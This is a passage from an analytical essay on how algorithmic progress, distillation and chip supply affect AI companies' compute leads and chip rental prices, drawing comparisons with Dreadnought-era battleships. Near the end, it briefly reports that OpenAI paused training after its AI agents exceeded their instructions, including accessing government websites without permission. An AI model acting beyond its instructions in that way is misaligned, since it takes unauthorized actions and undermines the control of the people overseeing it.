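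How long a leader keeps such a task to itself depends on the speed of progress. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, assume that compute per dollar grows 1.4-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency 2.8-fold, so a fixed budget buys 3.9 times as much effective compute each year. At that rate, a developer with a constant budget a tenth the size of the leader's reaches any threshold about 1.7 years after the leader's budget would have reached it. If algorithmic efficiency grew 5.6-fold a year instead, the wait would be 1.1 years. A lasting acceleration therefore shortens the time a leader keeps any such task to itself, although a single shared improvement doesn't shorten its lead in time over a rival that is growing its stockpile.

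Diminishing returns can also shrink a lead. A language model's *loss* measures how badly it predicts text, and Gundlach and colleagues use a widely used formula for it:

loss = 1070 × compute^−0.155 + 1.7

The table applies the formula to a rival that trains with 10²² operations and a leader that trains with 10²³. It leaves out the 1.7, which is error that no amount of compute removes.

| Shared improvement in efficiency | Rival's avoidable loss | Leader's avoidable loss | Gap |
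|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.416 | 0.291 | 0.125 |
| 10-fold | 0.291 | 0.204 | 0.087 |
| 100-fold | 0.204 | 0.143 | 0.061 |
| 1,000-fold | 0.143 | 0.100 | 0.043 |

In every row, the leader has ten times the rival's compute and 30 percent less avoidable loss. But the absolute gap in avoidable loss shrinks by 30 percent with each tenfold improvement in the algorithm, because both sides have less error left to remove.

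Gundlach and colleagues compare a "meek" developer, who always spends $1,000 on training, with a leader whose spending starts at $1,000 and grows 3.57-fold each year. The gap in loss between them widens for a little over three years and then narrows. With an exponent of −0.057, from an earlier estimate, the gap would widen for about ten years.

By the same formula, however, the gap narrows slowly. After ten years it is still 44 percent of its peak, although the bigger developer is by then spending about $340 million to the other's $1,000. After twenty years it is almost gone, but the bigger developer would have to be spending more than $100 trillion, roughly the world's yearly output.

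The evidence from real models is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues found that cheap models (50 cents to a dollar per million word fragments) had been catching up quickly with the best ones on MMLU-Pro. But the gap looked constant or even growing for models of a fixed size, their rough stand-in for a fixed training budget. They also doubt that their formula holds once models learn from their own practice rather than a fixed body of human text.

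### Why the measure of capability matters

In 2026 the same three researchers and two others qualified their result. Fogelson and colleagues argue that whether the gap closes depends on what one measures. For example, suppose the leader's model makes a mistake on 0.5 percent of the steps in a task and the rival's on 1 percent, and any mistake ruins the task.

| | Leader | Rival | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
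| Success on a ten-step task | 95.1% | 90.4% | 4.7 points |
| The same, after both cut mistakes tenfold | 99.5% | 99.0% | 0.5 points |
| Longest task finished half the time | 138 steps | 69 steps | 69 steps |
| The same, after both cut mistakes tenfold | 1,386 steps | 693 steps | 693 steps |

The gap nearly vanishes on the short task and grows tenfold on the length of task. Both rows describe the same two models.

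Fogelson and colleagues call a measure "meek" if the gap between a developer with fast-growing compute and one with slower-growing compute eventually disappears, and "mighty" if it doesn't. They prove that any measure with an upper limit, such as a score out of 100, is meek. Given reasonably regular growth, a measure without a limit is meek only if it grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which rises by only a small fixed amount when compute is squared. Capability measured as the plain logarithm of compute, the approximation used for the leader with 100 units and the rival with 10, is mighty.

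This resembles the choice between ratio, margin and lead in time for battleships. A buyer who needs a short piece of code checked will soon find the cheap model good enough, while one who wants a month-long project finished without help will keep paying for the best. In direct competition, such as trading or a lawsuit, a very small advantage can be enough to win most of the reward, according to Pilz and colleagues. The proofs also concern the long run. Even on a measure where the gap eventually narrows, it widens first, and a company that needs its lead for the next three years may not care about the gap in thirty years.

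### Different chips and a new scaling curve

The closest parallel to Dreadnought would be a method that runs much faster on a different kind of chip. Suppose existing chips run it at a tenth of the speed of chips designed for it. The leader's 100 old chips are then worth 10 new ones, and the rival's 10 are worth 1. As in 1906, the outcome depends on how much faster the leader can acquire the new kind than its rival. If each side buys 10 new chips, the leader has the equivalent of 20 and the rival 11, so the lead falls from tenfold to 1.8-fold. If the leader can still buy ten times as many new chips as the rival, its lead stays tenfold.

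Methods already differ in the hardware they need. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley et al., 2025) describes "mixture of experts" models, which contain many specialised sub-networks but use only a few of them for each word. This saves arithmetic, but the hardware must still hold the whole model in memory and pass data quickly between chips. A large modern cluster can do both, so the method suited companies that already had one. A method suited to an entirely different kind of machine would hurt those companies, but no method in the recent history of language models has come close to doing so.

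A lead can also disappear for a while when a new kind of training starts a new scaling curve. Suppose the leader has 100 units of compute and the rival 10, but developers have so far learned to use only 1 unit on the new kind of training. Both have that much, so they are equal on the skills it improves. Once developers learn to use 50 units, the rival doesn't have enough compute to match the leader, and the leader's larger stockpile is an advantage again.

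Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, were a change of this sort. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the change was worth as much as a tenfold increase in compute for pretraining, the long stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, though reasoning models cost more to run. The leader's chips stay just as useful after such a change, but its past spending on the old kind of training loses value. The leader regains its lead as fast as it can move its chips to the new kind.

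### When a better algorithm widens the lead

*Scale-dependent innovations* help large training runs more than small ones. If training error falls as compute to the power −0.05, ten times the compute cuts error by 11 percent. If a new method changes the exponent to −0.07, the same increase cuts error by 15 percent. Under the old method, a developer would have needed 25 times the compute to get that result, so the leader's tenfold lead is now as useful as a 25-fold lead used to be. In this case, sharing the algorithm with rivals makes the leader's stockpile worth more.

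Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues looked for this pattern in the history of language models. They trained small models of several designs, with up to 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). One design was a modern transformer, which almost all current language models use. Another was a transformer without four of the refinements researchers have added since 2017. A third was an LSTM, an older design that reads text one word at a time.

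The refinements helped by about the same factor at every size, but the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. If that trend held up to the training budgets of 2023, about 10²² operations, the first transformers would have a 352-fold advantage.

A later correction to how developers split extra compute between bigger models and more text added another 3.7-fold gain. Including the other changes they counted, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of 3,360-fold at that scale, and these two changes account for 88 percent of it in logarithms. At 10¹⁶ operations, the total gain might have been only 20-fold, less than chips improved over ten years.

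The difference between 20-fold and 3,360-fold comes from a long extrapolation, because the largest models in the experiment were thousands of times smaller than commercial ones. Few people have tried to find the best settings for a large LSTM, so the old design may look worse than it was. When the researchers raised and lowered the difference in exponents by a quarter, the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain.

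Sanderson and colleagues found weaker evidence of the same effect. They sorted well-known improvements into those that depend on scale and those that don't, then tested several on small models of two sizes. Together, three improvements that don't depend on scale made training 3.5 times as efficient. The scale-dependent ones made the smaller model worse and made little difference to the larger one. These results fit the theory but don't prove it, since neither model was big enough to benefit from the scale-dependent methods. For the transformer, they relied on published results from 2017, which put the gain at 20- to 50-fold.

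Josephson (2025), a member of the team, concluded in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that hardware and algorithms are complements, and made a rough guess that scale-dependent changes account for about 99 percent of the total gain so far. Both groups identify the transformer as the largest improvement of the period and find that it helped developers with large stockpiles more than those with small ones. Fogelson and colleagues add that, on a measure with an upper limit, even a steeper curve only delays convergence.

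### Compute as an input to research

A leader's chips may also help it find the next improvement. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pretraining improvements used in two openly released model families, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates the compute used for the experiments in each improvement's original paper.

Many of the improvements took little compute to invent. Someone with only the compute that trained GPT-2 in 2019, or with only eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, could have developed about half of them. The researchers behind the transformer ran their experiments on a single machine with eight older chips. A quarter of the improvements needed almost no training runs because they were faster ways to do the same arithmetic, though testing some of them required many chips at once.

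However, the compute used in experiments grew 2.53-fold a year, while chip performance per dollar grew only 1.3-fold. If the trend continues, the typical improvement in 2028 will take about 1,000 H100s. Barnett also points out that published papers leave out failed experiments and that the most advanced companies keep many of their results secret, so the compute actually needed was higher. On the other hand, researchers with fewer chips would have run their experiments more carefully.

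Josephson thinks compute gives its owners an advantage in research because the most important improvements may look useless in small experiments. The researcher Tom Davidson has objected that people can extrapolate from small experiments, and that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed even though very few companies can afford the largest runs. Josephson replies that "small" now means dozens or hundreds of H100s at the leading companies, far more than most independent researchers can get. This seems right, and it reconciles the two sets of findings. Someone with eight chips can invent a method, but it may take a large stockpile to discover that the method is worth using. A rival with less compute may therefore publish an idea that helps the leader more than itself.

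### A method that needs very little compute

All these estimates describe methods that resemble current ones. Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain in the hope of making future AI safe, expects the next important method to be very different. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that language models will never do everything people can do, but that a more brain-like kind of AI eventually will.

The human brain is the main evidence that there is a very powerful learning method that AI researchers have yet to find. Its learning method has to be simple enough for our genes to encode, and people invented farming, science and rockets with roughly the same brain design. The cortex, the brain's outer layer, looks like a single learning algorithm repeated across about 100 million similar units, and nobody knows how it works.

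Byrnes thinks this method would need surprisingly little compute. A system with human abilities and human speed could learn from scratch on about one gaming chip, with a thousandth of the compute that trained language models in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so that would be about 2 × 10²² operations. In practice, Byrnes expects developers to use something like ten H100s for a couple of weeks, or about 10²² operations. Once the method was known, tens of thousands of groups around the world could train such a system. Byrnes also thinks it would take at most two years to get from a version that looks unimpressive to one far beyond human ability, so a leader would have little time to react.

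If this is correct, a compute stockpile could no longer keep anyone out. This would be the most extreme form of the fixed-threshold problem, because almost every serious research group could reach the threshold of human ability. Fogelson and colleagues' distinction would then matter less, because a rival with a small compute budget would not have to wait years for progress to make that budget sufficient.

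The estimate of compute is the weakest part of the argument. In an earlier post, *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes estimated that the brain does at most about 10¹⁴ operations a second, close to what one high-end gaming chip can do. A commenter objected that the chip reaches that speed only when it multiplies large, dense blocks of numbers, while the brain's signals are sparse. If the objection is right, a brain-like algorithm would run slowly on existing chips, and whoever got chips designed for it would have the advantage.

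Byrnes also has to explain why nobody has found the method yet. He compares it to the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem that was still open in 2025 despite a million-dollar prize, and adds that many proofs look simple once found but were hard to find. Byrnes expected language models to serve only as handy research tools in the search, like a good code editor. If models that run on large clusters can make discoveries themselves, the owners of those clusters are well placed to find the method first.

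### What a stockpile is still good for

A commenter on Byrnes's post argues that the first working version of such a method would be inefficient and would appear on a very large cluster. Developers might begin with something a thousand times less efficient than the brain, which would need a thousand times 2 × 10²², or 2 × 10²⁵, the compute that trained GPT-4. On this view, someone with a big cluster could automate much of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superhuman system on a gaming chip. Byrnes sees no obstacle that would take so long to remove. Chess and Go programs favour the commenter's view, since they took many years to get from decent play to beating the best people.

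Even if Byrnes is right about training, developers still need chips to run what they have trained. GATE divides effective compute between training larger models and running more copies of existing ones as "digital workers". If one chip can run one worker of human ability, a company with 100,000 chips has 99,990 more workers than someone with ten chips. If a better algorithm then lets each chip run ten workers, the company's lead grows to 999,900. Each chip would also be far more useful than it is today, when it can't replace a whole person. Byrnes's own scenario involves a million fast copies working together, and enough chips already in the world to run hundreds of millions of such systems.

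Some of those workers could do AI research. Pilz and colleagues note that leading companies might use capable models as automated researchers to improve hardware and algorithms, which would widen their lead. A larger stock of chips would then help a company develop new methods faster. Ten times as many researchers would probably not have ten times as many good ideas, and they would need chips for their experiments. But a company that had to divide its chips between running the researchers and running their experiments would still want more chips.

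A stockpile also saves time, as the ready-made guns and turrets did for Dreadnought. A company with a large stock of chips is in an even better position because it can use a new method on all of them at once. A rival with a hundredth of the compute, growing fourfold a year, would need more than three years to run the method at the same scale, even if it learned the method on the same day. This advantage depends on the method running well on the chips the company already has, so a change of hardware threatens a stockpile more than any saving in compute does.

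A compute stockpile offers less protection when one capable rival is enough to cause the harm. Pilz and colleagues suggest that a company with more chips could run more copies of its models to defend against weaker ones, for example by finding software flaws before attackers do. This may fail in biology, because even a very good model may not find a cure for a toxin that a somewhat weaker one helped to design. The United States faced a similar problem once the Soviet Union had a few dozen hydrogen bombs, because having many times more warheads no longer kept American cities safe.

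## What recent AI breakthroughs did to leads and chip prices

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, the first reasoning model. About four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model with similar performance that anyone could download. Many investors concluded that powerful AI would need fewer chips, and Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lost about 17 percent of its market value in a day. If a better method can devalue a compute stockpile, this episode should have narrowed the lead of the companies with the most compute and lowered the price of chips.

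### How DeepSeek matched o1 so quickly

Developers make a reasoning model by following pretraining with a second stage of training that uses reinforcement learning to reward correct answers. The gains were largest in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result.

In January 2025 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, explained in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* why others could copy this so soon. Every company was still spending very little on the second stage, and raising that spending from $0.1 million to $1 million was enough to produce huge gains. Any developer with a strong pretrained model could therefore afford most of the improvement then available. Amodei called this a "crossover point" and expected it to end quickly, as companies raised their spending on the second stage to hundreds of millions of dollars and then billions. This matches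 the earlier example of a leader with 100 units of compute that has so far learned to use only one.

The compute estimates fit this explanation. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts the training of DeepSeek's R1 at 4 × 10²⁴ operations and that of OpenAI's o1 at 4 × 10²⁵. The o1 figure is a guess, which assumes that OpenAI built o1 on its earlier model GPT-4o and that the new training stage added little compute. If it is right, DeepSeek got a similar result with a tenth of the compute.

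R1 was also cheap because DeepSeek already had a good pretrained model, V3, released about a month earlier. DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at about $6 million. Amodei thought this was roughly what one should expect, though many people took it as proof of a radically cheaper method. He estimated that the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling about fourfold a year. V3 came out up to a year after comparable American models had finished training, and he judged it worse than them by about a factor of two in compute. Together, these differences would make a cost eight times lower normal. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's" to train. If that means $40 million, an eighth of it is $5 million.

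DeepSeek's $6 million figure also covered only the final training run. Bank of America called it misleading because it left out research, experiments and data, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. DeepSeek reportedly owned 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, worth about $1 billion, and Amodei guessed that the main American companies had only two or three times as many. So R1 is weak evidence that a company with few chips can match one with many.

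Amodei was not a neutral judge, since Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and he wrote the essay to defend American limits on chip exports to China. But his arithmetic is consistent with the measurements of Mertens and colleagues, who found that DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much out of its compute as a typical small developer, which is a good result but far from revolutionary.

### Whether the gap reopened

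In an interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, Amodei predicted that several companies would soon make models of R1's quality very cheaply while spending much more on stronger ones. The first part came true. Epoch AI found that several developers followed o1 within months, some with several times less training compute, and that after R1 a number of Chinese companies also began releasing their models for download.

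The evidence gives less support to his view that only a few companies would be able to keep up. By April 2026, the best Chinese models trailed the best American ones by about as much as before on Epoch AI's index of general ability. Models that anyone can download also trailed by a roughly constant amount. The gap in compute used for training had grown, though not dramatically. Tang Jie, who heads the Chinese company Zhipu AI, said the gap between the two countries may be widening, and Epoch AI notes that it already is on some measures.

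So the gap neither closed after R1 nor clearly reopened. Epoch AI tentatively attributes this to the overall difference in compute, which hadn't changed much either. Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies Zhipu AI and MiniMax combined. Epoch AI thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, because American companies are building data centres with millions of chips while export controls hold Chinese companies back. It is much less sure about the longer run.

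Followers' delays have been a matter of months, although the available figures measure different things.

| Case | Delay |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek's R1 after OpenAI's o1-preview | About 4 months |
| DeepSeek-V3 behind American models of similar quality, by Amodei's estimate | 7 to 10 months |
| A small academic team's near-copy of AlphaFold 2 | Within 7 months |

Academics rebuilt AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, from limited public information. The delay for DeepSeek's R1 is the shortest in the table, as Amodei's explanation predicts for a new kind of training in its first months. DeepSeek was further behind in ordinary pretraining, where the leaders had years of practice and spending.

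OpenAI's head start with o1 was about a tenth as long as Britain's with Dreadnought. But like Britain, the leading AI companies could outbuild the followers once the new type had appeared.

### How knowledge reaches the followers

A company with a tenth of the leader's compute can invent better methods, copy the leader's, or train on the output of the leader's models. Epoch AI asks whether any of these helps the follower more than the leader, since a method that both use equally leaves the gap at tenfold.

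Epoch AI expects invention to favour the leaders, if anyone, because a company with more chips can test more ideas and pay more for researchers. Most of the compute AI companies buy goes on experiments. OpenAI and Google, which have plenty of compute, produced the transformer, modern language models and reasoning models. Having few chips does push a company to economise, though, and DeepSeek has come up with several admired methods.

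Companies clearly do copy each other's methods, which is called *spillover*. Outsiders can sometimes work out a method from what a company publishes, without hiring any of its staff. Epoch AI compares the effect to the four-minute mile, since rivals put much more effort into a goal once somebody has shown it can be reached. American nuclear tests had a similar effect on Soviet scientists. But a follower that learned a new method on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and would usually need time to find out which details matter. MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, which they wouldn't have to do if they could simply copy what works. Leaders also copy followers, especially those that publish their models.

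*Distillation*, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, helps the follower more. DeepSeek used R1's answers to train smaller models from the Qwen2.5 family, made by the Chinese company Alibaba. Epoch AI gives the results on three tests. AIME is a difficult mathematics competition for school students, MATH is an easier set of competition problems, and GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.

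| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen, largest | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, smallest | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

A model with a fifth of R1's active parameters (those it uses for any one word) almost matched it on MATH but fell far behind on the other two tests. The smallest model did little better on GPQA than random guessing among the four possible answers. Distillation therefore transfers some skills to small models well and others poorly, and a follower that advertises only its best results will look closer to the leader than it is.

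Distillation needs surprisingly little data. About 4 billion tokens (word fragments) are enough to distil R1. Anthropic has accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of distilling its model Claude, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from conversations with Claude. Epoch AI guesses that, across a broad set of abilities, distillation shrinks a tenfold compute gap several-fold but doesn't close it.

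The growth rates given earlier can be used to convert these gaps into delays. If the compute in the largest training runs grows fourfold a year and methods improve 2.8-fold a year, the leader's effective compute grows about elevenfold a year. A rival with a tenth of the leader's chips, growing just as fast and using the same methods, would reach the leader's present effective compute in about 11 months. Matching the leader's present number of chips would take 20 months, but better methods make that unnecessary. If distillation cut the gap to about threefold, the delay would be about six months. The rates are rough, but these delays are close to those in the table of cases. A large compute lead combined with fast spillover would therefore be expected to produce a steady lag of some months, so the lag doesn't need to be explained by any one breakthrough.

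### What happened to the price of old chips

Amodei found the fall in Nvidia's shares "baffling". He thinks companies spend whatever they save through better methods on training smarter models, because a smarter model is worth so much. If so, making a given model cheaper would maintain or raise the demand for chips.

Two months after R1, Nvidia's chief executive at the time, Jensen Huang, identified Nvidia's own next product as another threat to the value of old chips. The Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, was then giving way to Blackwell. At the company's annual conference in March 2025, Huang said that once Blackwell was shipping in volume "you couldn't give Hoppers away", according to Lockwood's *GTC 2025 recap* (2025). In the same speech, which gave Laptop Mag's *I'm the chief revenue destroyer* (2025) its title, the most Huang said in Hopper's favor was that "there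 are circumstances where Hopper is fine".

Huang was selling the new chips, and Nvidia's figures varied with the comparison. NVIDIA's *GTC 2025* (2025) gives Blackwell 40 times Hopper's performance, while NBC Miami's *Nvidia's Huang says faster chips are the best way* (2025) reports a claim of 50 times the revenue for the improved Blackwell Ultra. Lockwood cites a more modest comparison from the keynote, in which both systems served models at the same quality. A megawatt of Hopper chips produced 2 million tokens a second, and a megawatt of Blackwell chips produced 9.2 million. If electricity were the only constraint, a Hopper system would have a residual value of about 0.22, close to the 0.2 assumed for the old battleships.

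Others expected the same. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), most people in the industry thought that Hopper rents would drop considerably as Blackwell spread. (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the type of chip that does most AI work.) Financial analysts criticised chip owners who spread the cost of their chips over six years. Rents did fall until October 2025, when a one-year contract for an H100 cost $1.70 an hour, but by March 2026 the price had risen to $2.35.

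Blackwell rents rose even faster. Tunguz (2026), an investor's blog, tracks rents for the B200, a Blackwell chip, using an index from the data company Ornn. Сизов (2026), in *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено*, a Ukrainian summary of a TechCrunch report, gives later figures from Ornn and SemiAnalysis.

| Chip and measure | Start | End | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, one-year contract, SemiAnalysis | $1.70 (October 2025) | $2.35 (March 2026) | +38% |
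| B200, Ornn | $2.31 (early March 2026) | $4.95 (late April 2026) | +114% |
| B200, Ornn | $6.38 (early September 2026) | $8.92 (early December 2026) | +40% |
| B200, SemiAnalysis | $5.52 (early September 2026) | $6.62 (early December 2026) | +20% |

*H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that H100s rented for $2.74 an hour in actual deals in mid-October 2026, while the median advertised price was $3.53. These indexes use different methods, so prices from one can't be compared with prices from another to show a trend. Rents did rise within each index.

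Demand explains much of the rise. Coding agents, video generators and freely downloadable models all needed chips to run. Reasoning models, the breakthrough that had alarmed Nvidia's shareholders, also use more compute per answer. Supply was short as well. Memory prices soared, server makers raised prices by even more, and some operators delayed or dropped new data centres. By spring 2026, customers had booked all the capacity due to come online until August or September. Some renewed H100 contracts at the rate they had signed two or three years before. SemiAnalysis sells rental data and helps arrange deals, so it benefits from a busy market, but Ornn's figures show the same trend.

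Huang was right that an old chip can lose value relative to a new one while its rent goes up. In April 2026 the B200 cost $1.80 an hour more than the H200, which puts the H200's rent at about $3.15 an hour and its residual value, measured by rent, at 0.64 of the B200's. In November 2025 the two had cost nearly the same. Tunguz reads the wider gap as a sign that old chips lose value when new models need new hardware. That seems right, but 0.64 is still about three times what Nvidia's comparison implied. One reason is that many jobs don't need the newest chip. SemiAnalysis found that the H100 was still the best value for some training work.

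### The fall in AI shares in 2026

AI shares fell sharply during 2026 despite rising rents, and they were still swinging widely in late November. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) describes investors growing impatient to see profits from all the data centres companies were building. Phillips expected the cost of providing AI to rise further, because borrowing was getting more expensive and regulators were resisting new construction, an issue in the November elections.

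Phillips also points to a squeeze on AI companies' profits. Over the year, chip rents rose while the price of tokens, which customers pay for, plunged. OpenAI and Anthropic were in a price war, and free models were undercutting both. Use of AI surged, but spending on it slowed sharply. Ara Kharazian, an economist at Ramp, which tracks companies' spending, told Phillips that the firms using AI most were slowing their spending fastest because a fairly cheap model could now do a lot of the work.

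Nvidia's troubles included allegations of chip smuggling into China and a new American rule against renting advanced chips remotely to Chinese users. Some investment bank researchers thought the new restrictions could cost Nvidia up to $66 billion in sales the following year.

Then in November some rents fell for the first time. SemiAnalysis found that contracts for the B300 and GB300, two of Nvidia's best chips, cost 10 percent less than in October. The firm attributed the drop to new supply, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？*, 2026). For most of the year, developers and big cloud companies had tied up nearly all new chips in contracts of up to five years, so few shorter contracts were signed. Now Nvidia and its partners were bringing more than 600 megawatts of chips online, mostly for contracts of one to three years. SpaceX, which also develops the AI model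 Grok, was building 3 gigawatts and planned to rent some of it out. The new rule on Chinese users had also left about 300 megawatts without tenants.

Musk replied that rents were still climbing for large clusters with fast connections and falling mainly for clusters of fewer than 5,000 chips. He had an interest in saying so because he rented out chips, but SpaceX was also trying to rent chips to run Grok and free its own data centre for training.

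His own company had just cut prices. SpaceX lowered the rent on small Blackwell clusters from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12, according to *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell芯片租金最高约35%* in 钛媒体, another Chinese outlet. Anthropic had also decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, which SpaceX offered to new tenants from early 2027 at about $5 an hour, some 23 percent below the going rate. That was still well above the $3.15 an hour that the H200 rented for in April.

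Parekh (2026), in the technology newsletter *AI*, saw the returned chips and lower rents as the first signs of a glut. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a "sudden overhang of supply", and its *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reports that some start-ups seem to have ordered too much. Silicon Data, another index company, had seen no effect on demand a few weeks after the new rule.

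None of these reports attributes the fall in shares to a new algorithm that reduces the need for chips. Better methods may have contributed indirectly by helping to make cheap models good enough to lower the price of tokens. If so, they hurt shares by reducing what AI companies could charge while those companies were paying more for chips.

### When cheaper AI needs more chips

In the mid-nineteenth century the British economist William Stanley Jevons observed that coal use rose as engines burned coal more efficiently. Economists call the extra use that follows a gain in efficiency the *rebound effect*, or the Jevons paradox when it outweighs the saving. A better algorithm could raise the value of a chip in the same way.

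Whether it does depends on the *price elasticity of demand*, which measures how strongly use responds to price. For a constant elasticity e, use is proportional to price^−e. Suppose 100 chips handle all of a company's requests, and a new method lets each chip do twice as much. The company passes the whole saving on, so the price halves and use grows by a factor of 2^e. The number of chips needed is then

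chips = 100 × 2^e ÷ 2

| Elasticity | Use after the price halves | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 times as much | 71 |
| 1 | 2 times | 100 |
| 1.2 | 2.3 times | 115 |
| 2 | 4 times | 200 |

Above an elasticity of 1, use more than doubles and the company needs more chips than before. Below 1, it can hand some back.

EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) reports that between October and November 2026 the average price of tokens fell by 39 percent and paid use rose by 79 percent, so spending rose by 8 percent. If the lower price were the only cause of the increase in use, the price elasticity of demand would be roughly 1.2, just high enough for the increase in use to outweigh the saving from lower prices.

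But use was already growing, and spending had risen by 40 percent the month before. If use would have grown by 40 percent in November without a price cut, the cut added only about 28 percent, and the elasticity would be 0.5. In that case, cheaper tokens lowered spending below what it would otherwise have been. One month of data isn't enough to tell which estimate is closer to the truth. The average price also falls when customers move to cheaper models, even if no company cuts a price.

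Token prices can also fall because two companies undercut each other without becoming more efficient. Each token then needs as much compute as before, so when lower prices increase use, demand for chips rises too, while the companies earn less on each token. That would produce the pattern Phillips describes, with chip rents up and token prices down.

Training differs from everyday use because a developer doesn't train more models when each gets cheaper, but it can spend the savings on a larger one. Amodei gives the example of a method that doubles efficiency, cutting the cost of a result from $10 million to $5 million. A company that wants the best model will still spend the $10 million, and probably more. The limit, he says, is how much money it has. By late 2026 investors were asking how much money developers had, so demand from training can no longer be taken for granted.

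The rebound fails when customers have no more work to give the model. A hospital that wants a model to read all its scans will not order more scans just because reading them costs half as much. The rebound also fails if the seller keeps the saving instead of lowering its price, or if something other than compute limits customers' use, such as the time their staff need to check the results.

Use can also grow too slowly to offset a gain in efficiency. A method a thousand times more efficient, like the one Byrnes expects, would leave most chips idle until use had grown a thousandfold. At November's growth rate, that would take a year. If use doubled every six months, it would take five years, and a company that had borrowed to buy its chips might not survive that long.

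### Which assets lost value

Trained models lost value fastest. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out 15 months after GPT-4, beat it on almost every test and cost customers about a tenth as much. At that rate, an unchanged model would be worth about 16 percent of its original price after a year. Similarly, a free alternative to OpenAI's o1 appeared within about four months. The money companies had spent on these models was gone, and rivals could match them for less. When the better model comes from the same company, as it often does, the company devalues its own earlier model.

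The chips that trained the models kept their value far better. An H100 rented for 38 percent more in March 2026 than five months earlier, after a year in which nearly every developer had adopted reasoning models and token prices had kept falling. This is good evidence that the algorithmic progress of 2025 and 2026 didn't make chips less useful. It is weaker evidence about future progress, because rents also rose for reasons unrelated to algorithms, such as the price of memory, and because the new methods all ran well on companies' existing chips. The November price cuts showed that a large enough supply of new chips can lower rents without a breakthrough.

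Unpublished know-how protects a lead only partly. OpenAI hid o1's reasoning from users, but others still worked out how to build a model like it. What the leaders have learned from their own experiments is harder to copy than a single idea, and it still saves them some of the work that MiniMax and Zhipu AI have to do.

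## When an AI company gains by releasing or withholding a breakthrough

OpenAI sold access to o1 but hid the text of the model's reasoning, so it released a breakthrough while withholding part of it. Most decisions about secrecy in AI are mixed like this. A company decides whether to pursue a line of research, whether to use the result only internally, whether to hide the method behind its products, and whether to publish.

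### What each choice reveals

| Choice | What the company gets | What rivals can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the research alone | Nothing | Very little, unless staff take the idea elsewhere |
| Use the result only internally | Faster research and better later products | Almost nothing until the company shows results or staff leave |
| Sell access and hide the method | Revenue | That the thing is possible, how well it works, and outputs to train on |
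| Publish | Reputation, users, recruits and outside improvements | The method, a working copy of the model, or both |

A company that drops a line of research gives its rivals nothing to copy, but it can't stop them from finding the same result. The nearest public example is OpenAI's temporary pause in training its most advanced models in September 2026. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the pause came after the company disclosed that its AI agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without permission. Rivals could infer from the announcement that OpenAI had models capable enough to do this.

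A company can use a breakthrough internally without outsiders noticing, but companies sometimes want the credit. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published a large set of new mathematical results, which its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes to an "internal frontier model". *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) counts 722 papers. Rivals learned that a model could do this, much as Soviet scientists learned from the Mike test that a very large hydrogen bomb could work. The papers were of little use for distillation, because even at 50,000 tokens each they would total about 36 million tokens, less than 1 percent of the 4 billion that are enough to distil R1.

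Selling access to a model reveals much more, because customers can keep asking questions and collecting the answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes three Chinese companies using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. One of the companies, MiniMax, was responsible for 13 million of them. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

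A developer can publish a breakthrough by explaining the method in a paper or by releasing *open weights*, the numbers a model learned in training, which anyone can download, run and modify. If it releases only the weights, rivals get a working model but not the method used to train it.

### The same method on two balance sheets

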